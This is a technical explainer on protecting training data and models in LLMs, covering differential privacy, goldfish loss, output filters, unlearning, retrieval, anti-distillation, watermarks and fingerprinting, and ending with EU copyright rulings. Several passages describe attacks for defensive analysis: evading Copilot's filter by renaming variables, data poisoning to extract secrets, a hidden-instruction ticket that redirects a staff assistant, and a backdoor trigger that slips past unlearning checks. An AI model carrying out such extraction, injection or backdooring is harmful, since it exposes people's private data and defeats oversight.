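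Differential privacy limits the influence of each record on the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training algorithm that involves some randomness. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, training produces nearly the same distribution of models whether or not the record is in the training data. $\delta$ makes a small allowance for cases where the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails.

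The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each step of gradient descent. It calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here $B$ is the number of records in the batch and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. If $C = 1$, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This limits how much an unusual ticket can change the weights, and the noise helps to hide whether that ticket was included. Large batches reduce the damage to accuracy, because the noise stays the same size while the sum of the gradients grows.

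The value of $\varepsilon$ sets a ceiling on an attacker's success. Suppose the attacker could guess a secret with probability $\kappa$ without the model. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, show that access to the model raises the chance to at most

$$\delta + e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$$

Ignoring $\delta$, which is normally tiny, this gives the following limits for a single guess:

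| Secret | Without the model | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random eight-digit account number | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 13.5 million | 1 in 33,500 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Random four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 3.4 | No useful limit |

The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore protect an account number well but a PIN hardly at all. These are the worst cases the guarantee allows, and real attacks usually achieve much less.

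For membership inference, the guarantee caps the AUC at $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, again ignoring $\delta$. That is 0.525 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.88 for $\varepsilon = 2$ and 0.9997 for $\varepsilon = 8$. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, measured what attacks achieve in practice. For a version of Pythia with a billion parameters, fine-tuned on Enron emails, the AUCs were:

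| Fine-tuning | Attacker's reference model | No privacy | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Fine-tuned on similar emails | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| All weights | Fine-tuned on similar emails | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| LoRA | Original public model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| All weights | Original public model | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

At $\varepsilon = 8$ the guarantee would allow a nearly perfect attack, yet a customer who compared a LoRA-tuned assistant with its public base model would do little better than chance. The 0.66 in the second row exceeds the theoretical limit of 0.525. If the guarantee held, something other than leakage must have helped the attack, perhaps a difference between the emails inside and outside the training set.

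Marek and colleagues also found that attacks usually worked better when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data. A value of $\varepsilon$ that protected against attacks in one experiment may therefore not protect a firm's own data as well.

### What VaultGemma lost in accuracy

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. Google used the same 13 trillion tokens as for its Gemma 2 model. The privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

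Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples. The model did not produce the next 50 tokens of any sample, even approximately. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount of their training data.

The model is much less capable than an ordinary one of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
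|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

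Feldman's theory would predict the steep drop on trivia, because few documents mention an obscure fact. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss in longer answers. On science topics, the average factual-accuracy score was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3.

Fine-tuning a public model with differential privacy avoids much of the accuracy loss that comes from private training from scratch, because the model has already learned language and general facts without noise. But it protects only the fine-tuning data, and anything the public model memorized in pretraining stays in the weights.

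### Secrets that appear in several records

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and it counts repeated sequences as separate units. The guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$ for a secret that appears in $k$ units. At $\varepsilon = 2$, seven copies raise the value to 14, and the upper limit on the chance of extracting an eight-digit number rises from 1 in 13.5 million to about 1 in 83. With ten copies, the guarantee no longer limits that chance. Google's tests found no memorization despite the repeats, so the model may be safer than the guarantee implies, but nobody can prove this from $\varepsilon$ alone.

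*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to creating private synthetic data, recommends protecting all of a user's records together, rather than each record separately, whenever possible. Developers still have to decide which records belong to which user, since an email could belong to its sender alone or to everyone it concerns.

If one of the accounting firm's customers has put the same account number in 40 tickets, protecting each ticket separately does little to protect that number. The firm needs to limit the combined influence of all the customer's tickets on the model. This usually makes the model less accurate, because a customer with 40 tickets can then affect it no more than a customer with one.

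Neither choice protects an engineer's fix that appears in replies to 300 customers. The assistant has to learn the fix to be useful, and differential privacy allows it to learn what many records share. The method protects customers' personal details much better than it protects the firm's trade secrets.

### An attack on DP-SGD without a privacy guarantee

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that bypasses differential privacy. The attacker tampers with training to make the model memorize a secret the attacker has never seen, such as the social security number in the record "SSN number for Alice is 109387344".

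The attacker adds 100 records with the same wording but random numbers, and makes training lower the probability of those numbers. Ordinary training on the real record raises the probability of the correct number. In GPT-2 Small, this increased the model's probability for the correct number from 7% to 92%. When the attacker could only contribute data and had no control over the loss, the probability reached 44%.

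DP-SGD stopped the model from writing the number when prompted. The researchers then tried to find it another way, by measuring the model's loss on candidate numbers and on slightly altered versions of each. If the model has singled out one number, its loss is low there and rises sharply when a digit changes. They ranked the candidates by the size of that rise:

| Noise multiplier | $\varepsilon$ | Validation loss | Position of the secret |
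|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | In the top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | In the top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | In the top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | In the top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | First |

An infinite $\varepsilon$ means there was no privacy guarantee, and even values of 100 and 500 provide practically none. The secret ranked first only in the runs with infinite $\varepsilon$. The researchers' evidence that the model remained useful comes from the last row, where the noise was one ten-thousandth of the largest contribution that one record could make, compared with about 0.61 times that contribution for VaultGemma.

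At $\varepsilon = 10$ the attack ranked the secret only among the top 100 candidates, in a model whose loss was about seven times that of the useful one. The experiment also tested only one secret in one small model. It therefore doesn't show that an attacker can defeat a meaningful guarantee. The definition of differential privacy covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs full of poisoned records, so adding such records can't break the guarantee.

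The result still shows that DP-SGD with hardly any noise can stop a model from writing a secret while leaving the secret easy to find from the model's losses. A developer who claims to use DP-SGD should therefore state $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the unit of data the guarantee protects.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

A cheaper method is the goldfish loss, introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024). It leaves a fraction of the tokens out of the training loss:

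$$L = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t \in G} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $G$ is the set of tokens that remain, for example three out of four. The model still reads the other tokens as context but never trains to produce them. A fixed calculation on the preceding few tokens decides which ones to skip, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps.

A model reciting the passage has to guess each token that was skipped in training. If training skips one token in four, a 50-token continuation has about 12 of these gaps. A model that guesses each one correctly half the time will get all 12 right about once in 4,096 attempts, even if it has memorised every other token perfectly.

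Models trained this way learned somewhat less than ordinary models from the same amount of text. They caught up after training on the same number of unskipped tokens, which takes about a third more text when training skips one token in four.

Later tests confirm the effect on long passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes models with one, three and eight billion parameters whose training data repeated passages from old books up to 128 times. The researchers prompted them with 50 tokens and scored the next 500 for overlap with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The ordinary eight-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

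In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers continued training models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters and skipped half the tokens. Exact reproduction fell to about the rate for text the researchers hadn't trained them on. The rate rose slightly for the larger model, probably because it had already memorized some of the skipped tokens from Wikipedia during pretraining.

The goldfish loss gives weaker protection to short secrets. If an account number takes up three tokens and training skips one in four at random, there is a 42% chance that it skips none of them. Near-duplicates can also fill the gaps, because a changed word may alter which later tokens training skips. Membership inference may still work, since training lowers the loss on the remaining tokens.

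### Filtering answers

An output filter compares the model's answer with the training data and blocks matches. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built one that checks each token as the model generates it (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022). If a token would complete a sequence from the training data, the model must pick another. The filter's index for the 800-gigabyte Pile took up just 1.6 gigabytes because it covered only sequences that occur more than once.

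The filter blocked every exact match that it covered, but the models still produced close copies. They misspelled a word, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorized text. Even without a filter, the measured rate of memorization was up to twice as high when close copies were counted along with exact ones.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked suggestions sharing about 150 characters with public code. It stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game *Quake*. But when Ippolito and colleagues gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote the same function with French names. When they put a comment marker before each line of the prompt, it wrote out the original function as a comment.

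A filter could work better for account numbers, because a number with a wrong digit is useless to an attacker. But the attacker could still ask for the digits in words or with spaces between them. Blocking an output may also confirm that the text was in the training data.

Filters leave the weights unchanged, so they do nothing against someone who has the weights file. Training a model to refuse has the same weakness. Ahmed and colleagues recovered long passages of books from services with such safeguards, as did Liu and colleagues.

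### Unlearning and relearning

If a customer asks the accounting firm to delete a ticket, the firm may want to remove it from the weights as well. Unlearning methods try to do this without training the model again from the beginning. The developer supplies the text to forget and a sample of text to retain. A simple method raises the loss on the first and lowers it on the second:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) - \eta \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

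An unlearned model should behave like one that never trained on the forgotten text, but often unlearning only makes the text harder to retrieve. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a test that fine-tunes an unlearned model on harmless data that doesn't include the target text. Unlearned models tend to recover the text after this fine-tuning, whereas a model retrained without it ideally wouldn't. Che and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models recovered removed text word for word after light fine-tuning on loosely related public data.

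Models can also regain broader knowledge after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports tests on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after researchers had tried to remove its knowledge of biological and computer security hazards. A modest amount of further training restored about 27 percentage points of accuracy for one unlearning method and 30 for another. Some models seemed to resist only because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities.

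Relearning tests that reuse the removed data are less convincing, because any model can learn from examples it is given. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test that uses only ten of the removed examples, and *BLADE* (2026) reports that two unlearning methods performed worse after one pass over the full set. These tests need a comparison with a model that never saw the data, to show how much the unlearned model retained from its original training.

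Unlearning can also help reveal the text it removes. *TRACE* (2026) presents an attack for someone who has the weights from before and after unlearning. The attack uses the differences between them to find likely tokens from the removed text, then assembles those tokens into fluent sequences. Developers often keep old versions of a model in case an update fails, so both sets of weights may well be on the same server.

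It is also hard to verify that unlearning has worked. Che and colleagues show that a dishonest developer could release a model that passes the usual loss-based checks but outputs a document in full when given a secret trigger.

A firm with a LoRA adapter can remove the ticket more reliably by deleting it from the training data, training a new adapter from the public model and destroying the old one. This takes far less compute than retraining a whole language model, and the new adapter can't contain the ticket unless another record repeats it.

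### Keeping the tickets in a database

The accounting firm would usually do better to keep the tickets out of the weights. With retrieval-augmented generation, the assistant searches a database for relevant tickets and adds them to the model's prompt. The firm can delete a ticket from the database at once, and someone who steals the weights gets none of the tickets.

The firm must check permissions before the search. If a customer asks about a failed tax filing, the software should search only that customer's tickets and the shared help articles. The model then never receives another customer's ticket, so no prompt can make it reveal one. Telling the model to keep other customers' tickets secret would be much weaker, because the text would already be in the prompt.

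Engineers would have to write up fixes without names or account details before sharing them between customers, and they will sometimes leave one in. Any customer can also copy what the assistant retrieves, so a fix that the firm wants to keep as a trade secret doesn't belong in the shared collection.

Fine-tuning may still be worthwhile for tone or product vocabulary. The firm could train on a few hundred replies that its engineers have rewritten, or on more tickets with differential privacy applied per customer. It should remove near-duplicates first and make as few passes over the data as possible.

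Retrieval without strict permissions could leak more than fine-tuning, because it puts the exact text in the model's prompt. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack on a database of medical conversations. One defence returned only documents very similar to the question, but the attack still had an extraction rate of 24.6% at a setting that excluded about half the relevant documents. Mixing in public documents barely slowed the attack's early progress, though it reduced a measure of later success from 44.2% to 33.5%.

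*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes other defences that reject suspicious questions or summarize documents before the user sees anything. A summary can still disclose the contents of a ticket, just as a paraphrase can get past an output filter.

Permissions can also fail, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in retrieval systems, lists failures of internal access control among the causes of leaks. An employee might file a ticket under the wrong customer, or the software might save one customer's answer and show it to another. Staff assistants are particularly risky because they can usually search every customer's tickets. An attacker could submit a ticket containing hidden instructions, which the staff assistant might follow when an engineer opens the ticket.

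The firm also has to control the use of the assistant's conversation logs, which contain passages from the tickets it retrieved. If the firm later fine-tunes a model on those logs, the tickets can end up in the weights after all.

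## Tests of defences that protect the model

Even if the accounting firm keeps its tickets out of the weights, a competitor can copy the assistant by training on its answers. The firm can try to prevent this by giving customers less information, or by changing the answers so that a model trained on them learns less. It can also prepare to prove the copying afterwards, for example by hiding a mark in its answers that the copy would pick up.

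### Giving customers less information

A service that withholds logits and doesn't let users set biases blocks most attacks that calculate weights, including the one on the last layer of OpenAI's models. These restrictions do little against distillation, since Krishna and colleagues' student models did almost as well when trained on labels alone.

Hiding a model's probabilities also hurts the owners of training data, because customers can no longer compare those probabilities with the public model's to check whether the firm trained on their tickets.

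Query limits slow a competitor down. Gudibande and colleagues needed about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs to bring a student model close to ChatGPT's performance on one narrow task. If the firm allowed 50 questions a day per account, collecting that many would take 120 days with one account or 12 days with ten. A stricter limit would also hinder honest customers with large finance departments.

Large providers have the same problem on a much bigger scale. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If each account sent 100 requests a day, 20,000 accounts could send two million a day. In written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access.

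Providers increasingly hide reasoning traces because these can teach a student model much more than final answers can. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI doesn't show its models' reasoning by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. Anthropic returns Claude's full reasoning only as an encrypted copy, which the customer's software sends back with the next request so that Claude can build on it.

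### Choosing tokens that teach less

A service can also show the reasoning but alter it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the teacher model choose each token partly by how much training on it would harm a student model.

The defender doesn't know which model the attacker will train, so it uses another model, the proxy, as a stand-in. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell$ its loss on a set of problems. For a small training step on the token $x$, the change in that loss is proportional to

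$$\Delta(x) = \bigl\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(x \mid \text{text so far}; \theta_P) \bigr\rangle$$

If $\Delta(x)$ is positive, learning to produce $x$ makes the proxy worse at the problems. The teacher then draws its next token from

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{\tau} + \lambda \Delta(x)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. With $\lambda = 0$ the teacher answers normally. Suppose only three tokens are possible and $\tau = 1$:

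| Token | Teacher's probability | $\lambda\Delta$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | −0.5 | 32% |
| Second | 30% | 0.5 | 44% |
| Third | 10% | 1.0 | 24% |

The defence more than doubles the chance of the third token, to which the teacher gave a low probability. If the token only makes the phrasing unusual, the reader loses little, but it could also introduce a mistake or nonsense.

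Calculating $\Delta$ this way would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this by calculating $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$ once, in advance. They make a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly in the direction of $g$, which makes it worse at the problems, and use

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x; \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(x; \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

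The teacher favours tokens to which the worse copy of the proxy assigns a higher probability than the original does. The provider has to run the proxy twice for every token the teacher generates.

In the experiments, the teacher was a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, each with about three billion parameters, so the defence can work even if the defender guesses the student's model family wrong. The researchers compared it with raising the teacher's temperature, which makes the traces more random and therefore worse for training. Raising the temperature enough to push the student's accuracy below its level before distillation cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still scored 70%.

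That is a much better trade-off, but few customers would pay for a model with such damaged reasoning. At a setting where the teacher scored 70.8%, it began its answer to a question about a painter's sales by repeating "fiber" and claiming that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, a kind of message between computers. It then solved the problem correctly. A milder setting, where the teacher scored 82.0%, produced a readable trace with a few slips, such as "1000 minus 95" where it meant 100.

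### Making the altered traces look normal

Visible damage also weakens the protection because an attacker can recognize damaged traces and leave them out of the training data, as Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often inserts irrelevant tokens at the start of a trace and between paragraphs.

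Several methods from 2026 therefore try to keep the text fluent. Hartman and colleagues delete sentences that strongly influence the model's answer but whose content is redundant, so the remaining reasoning is still readable. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the teacher first reasons normally, and a second step rewrites the result. This reduced the accuracy of two fairly capable student models, with four and eight billion parameters. The second step was essential, because when the researchers asked the teacher for flawed reasoning directly, students' accuracy stayed within 3% of their accuracy with clean traces.

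*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) complicates the presentation of the reasoning to distract the student from its core steps. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) replaces the proxy with a small adapter on the teacher, so the provider doesn't have to run a second model for every answer. The provider trains the adapter in advance and can adjust its strength with one setting. In the paper's example of a school mathematics problem, antidistillation sampling mixed languages and left malformed fragments, while the adapter produced a cleaner trace.

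The simplest approach changes only the style of the reasoning trace. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) has the teacher write its reasoning in a persona chosen to make the trace harder to learn from, and varies the persona between requests. It relies on an earlier finding that students gain much of their benefit from reasoning traces by imitating the style. If that is right, a provider could make a trace much less useful for training without changing its logic.

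Removing sentences from a reasoning trace may make it less useful to the customer, even if it still reads fluently. A customer who reads the reasoning to check an answer could need a sentence that the defence removed, and wouldn't know it was missing.

### When the attacker keeps training

Researchers have usually tested these defences by evaluating the student model immediately after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a serious competitor would also train the student with reinforcement learning. In almost all their comparisons, reinforcement learning alone produced a more accurate model than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced the most accurate model.

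Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, with a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 billion. The three settings lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. Right after distillation, the students performed worse than one trained on clean traces. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with that student, and they were more accurate than a model that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the teacher too inaccurate for anyone to use. The researchers think even a 10% loss is probably too much for a commercial service.

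Reinforcement learning can improve a student that rarely succeeds. A student that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will usually fail it on an ordinary test, but has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training can then make the successful answers more likely. It fails only if every attempt is wrong, as with the secrets that GRPO failed to store. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increases the number of problems a model can solve at least occasionally. The altered traces probably still had this effect, even though they reduced the student's accuracy on a single attempt.

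The same problem affects summaries of reasoning, which the main American providers return instead of full traces. After reinforcement learning, Javaheri and colleagues obtained similar improvements from summaries and final answers as from full traces. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to approximately reconstruct the reasoning. They could run reinforcement learning only on models with up to three billion parameters, so the effect on a frontier developer's model could be larger or smaller.

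### Anthropic's restrictions and what they cost

Anthropic restricted how customers reuse Claude's encrypted reasoning in response to the campaigns it disclosed in 2026. Its help page *Preserved thinking* explains that when a customer sends the reasoning back, Claude's API now checks whether the earlier part of the conversation has changed. If it has, the request fails unless the customer chooses to continue without that reasoning. On several models the check applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts.

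Anthropic acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, such as shortening a long one or changing the tools that Claude can use. Developers who do this may now have to rewrite their software. If they drop the reasoning instead, Claude may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Some models' reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. This makes harvested transcripts harder to reuse, and it stops anyone who obtains a leaked transcript from getting private information out of the reasoning.

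One drawback affects people whose data is in a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide tells developers who remove personal data from a conversation's history to also remove all the reasoning that came after it. Suppose the accounting firm ran its assistant on Claude and a customer pasted in the wrong account number. To follow the guide, the firm would have to delete Claude's later reasoning along with the number, so it would have a reason to leave the number in place.

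Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests its new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range, as a 10- to 100-fold reduction in extracted reasoning tokens. Anthropic also reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% and tens of thousands of banned accounts.

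A false-positive rate of 0.1% can still affect many people. If this rate is per account, a provider with a million honest accounts could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. If the provider also caught 20,000 fraudulent accounts, about one in 21 flagged accounts would belong to an honest customer.

The reported reduction counts only the extraction that Anthropic detects. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 million tokens a month, all detected, and now extract 5 million that Anthropic detects and 20 million that it mistakes for ordinary use. Anthropic would measure a drop of 95%, although the real drop was 75%. Some distillers may also have only paused while they adapted, and a few weeks of data can't show whether they did.

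A 99% drop in data may also reduce what a competitor learns by less than 99%. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by 99%, about 1.5 million would remain, far more than the *s1* student needed. The restrictions may still matter a great deal if they cut off the most valuable reasoning, but the published figures measure only the number of tokens, not their value.

### Why prevention can only raise the cost

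Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where a researcher needs every step and a competitor would want to train on those same steps. A provider that leaves some out harms both of them. It can refuse to serve people it suspects, but a competitor can learn from any answer that is good enough for an honest customer.

Prevention can still work if it makes copying more expensive than the alternative. Suppose a competitor could pay accountants $5 per answer to write 6,000 support answers, or $30,000 in total. If fake accounts, query limits and discarded answers push the cost of a usable answer from the firm's assistant above $5, the competitor has no financial reason to copy it. The alternative may cost far more for a frontier model, so the defence has to raise the cost of copying by much more.

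### Watermarks that pass to a student

A determined competitor can still get some of a model's answers, so the provider may want evidence that the competitor trained on them. For this it can use a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's outputs. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red" at each position. The service adds a small amount to the logits of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often than chance.

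A student that trains on such text learns some of the same preferences. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. To test a suspect model, the provider counts how many of its $T$ tokens are green. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and $G$ tokens of the output are, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

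With half the vocabulary green, an unrelated model should produce about 5,000 green tokens in 10,000. If the suspect produces 5,300, $z = 6$, and the probability of a count at least that high by chance is about one in a billion. No reader would notice this excess of three percentage points. The calculation assumes the tokens are independent, so Sander and colleagues count repeated combinations of a token and its context only once.

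In tests with access to the suspect model's weights, the watermark was detectable with a $p$-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text carried it. The $p$-value is the probability of evidence at least this strong if the suspect had not trained on the watermarked text. A provider limited to ordinary queries has less information and needs a stronger trace of the watermark.

Paraphrasing the answers before training weakens the watermark, because it changes the tokens that carry it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that an attacker could eliminate the inherited watermark and keep most of what the student had learned. A watermark is also faint where there is little choice of words, as in arithmetic, because the correct digit may not be one the watermark favours.

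Even a clear result shows only that the student trained on the provider's text, not how the developer obtained it. DeepSeek says it picked up OpenAI answers from web pages. If those answers had carried a watermark, DeepSeek's model might have inherited it even if nobody had used fake accounts to collect them.

### Fingerprints and tests of descent

A fingerprint is a feature of a model that identifies its copies or descendants. Some models have one without special training, such as the set of possible logits that Finlayson and colleagues used to identify a model. A developer can also plant one by training the model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) did in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. This behaviour could survive later fine-tuning.

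If the accounting firm chose a random eight-digit number as the reply to its secret question, an unrelated model would have a one in 100 million chance of producing it on the first try. The reply could expose someone who stole the weights and sold access to them, but it wouldn't expose a competitor who distilled the assistant, because the competitor would never have asked the question.

Planted fingerprints perform poorly against thieves who expect them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that bypassed all ten of the recent fingerprinting schemes they tested while keeping the models useful. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether fingerprints survived ordinary changes such as further fine-tuning.

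Someone with both models' weights can test directly whether one model descends from the other. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the fact that the hidden units in a layer are interchangeable before training. Shuffling them, along with their connections, gives a network that computes the same outputs and that training was equally likely to produce. So if two models started from independent random weights, units in matching positions are no more alike than units in different positions, whereas they remain similar if one model descends from the other.

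The test makes $N$ shuffled copies of model $A$ and measures how similar each is to model $B$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies at least as similar to } B \text{ as } A \text{ is}}{N + 1}$$

With 999 copies, the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.001. Zhu and colleagues also used statistics that give much smaller $p$-values without so many copies. The $p$-values are exact whatever data the models trained on, as long as the training method treats all the hidden units alike. Among 210 pairs of open-weight models, the tests identified every pair that wasn't independent.

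A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the stolen model's units, which leaves its answers unchanged. The researchers therefore built a second test that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It withstood shuffling and even the retraining of individual layers from scratch. Its error rate hasn't been proven, but its $p$-values appeared valid in experiments. The test also identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

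When a suspect model's weights are private, the order of the training data can help show whether it descends from the developer's model. Models tend to remember text from late in training better, so a descendant should give slightly higher probabilities to texts that its ancestor saw late. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for a correlation between those probabilities and the training order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model can show such a correlation only by chance.

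They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and in all but six cases the $p$-value was about one in 100 million or lower. They could also work from text alone. This took only a few hundred tokens when they repeated the last part of the ancestor's training on reshuffled data for comparison, and several hundred thousand when they used a method without retraining.

None of these descent tests is designed to detect distillation, because a student that starts from its own random weights isn't a descendant in this sense. They are also poorly suited to the accounting firm, which started from a public model. If a competitor started from the same model, Zhu and colleagues' test would classify the two assistants as related even if the competitor had copied nothing from the firm.

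The firm could instead shuffle its tickets before fine-tuning, record their order and test whether a rival's assistant shows traces of that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the order of pretraining data, which contains far more examples than the firm's archive, so the firm's evidence might be too weak. Testing the rival's service would also require sending the rival the text of customers' confidential tickets.

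## Court rulings and regulators' opinions: whether weights contain a copy

Evidence that a model memorized a book, or that a rival trained on a model's answers, helps the owner of the book or model only if the law gives that owner a claim. Courts apply a legal definition of a copy to the works named in the lawsuit, using the proof the parties bring, rather than measuring how much a model has memorized in general. Two courts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether weights contain a copy, even if they accept the same experimental results.

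Three European rulings have addressed the question directly:

| Case | Works in dispute | Copy in the weights? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | Lyrics by nine German songwriters | Yes | Pending |
| Getty Images v Stability AI, London, November 2025 | Getty's photographs | No | Heard in November 2026 |
| GEMA v Suno, Munich, July 2026 | Six songs | Yes | Deadline still open in early September 2026 |

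### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. Fairly simple prompts were enough to produce them, according to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*. A Munich court found infringement both in the chatbot's answers and in the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models themselves.

EU law gives authors control over reproduction of their work "by any means and in any form". The court held that this covers lyrics stored as probability values in a model's parameters, as Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* explains. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody can identify which weights hold a particular song's lyrics.

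The court also considered the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. It treated preparing the training data, training the model and using the finished model as three separate phases. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the exception did not apply because memorised lyrics remain in the finished model, where they no longer serve the purpose of analysis.

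Open Future reads the judgment as allowing training under the exception as long as the model memorizes nothing. If that is right, the legality of training depends partly on a result the developer can't fully predict. Developers would then have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to remove duplicates from the training data.

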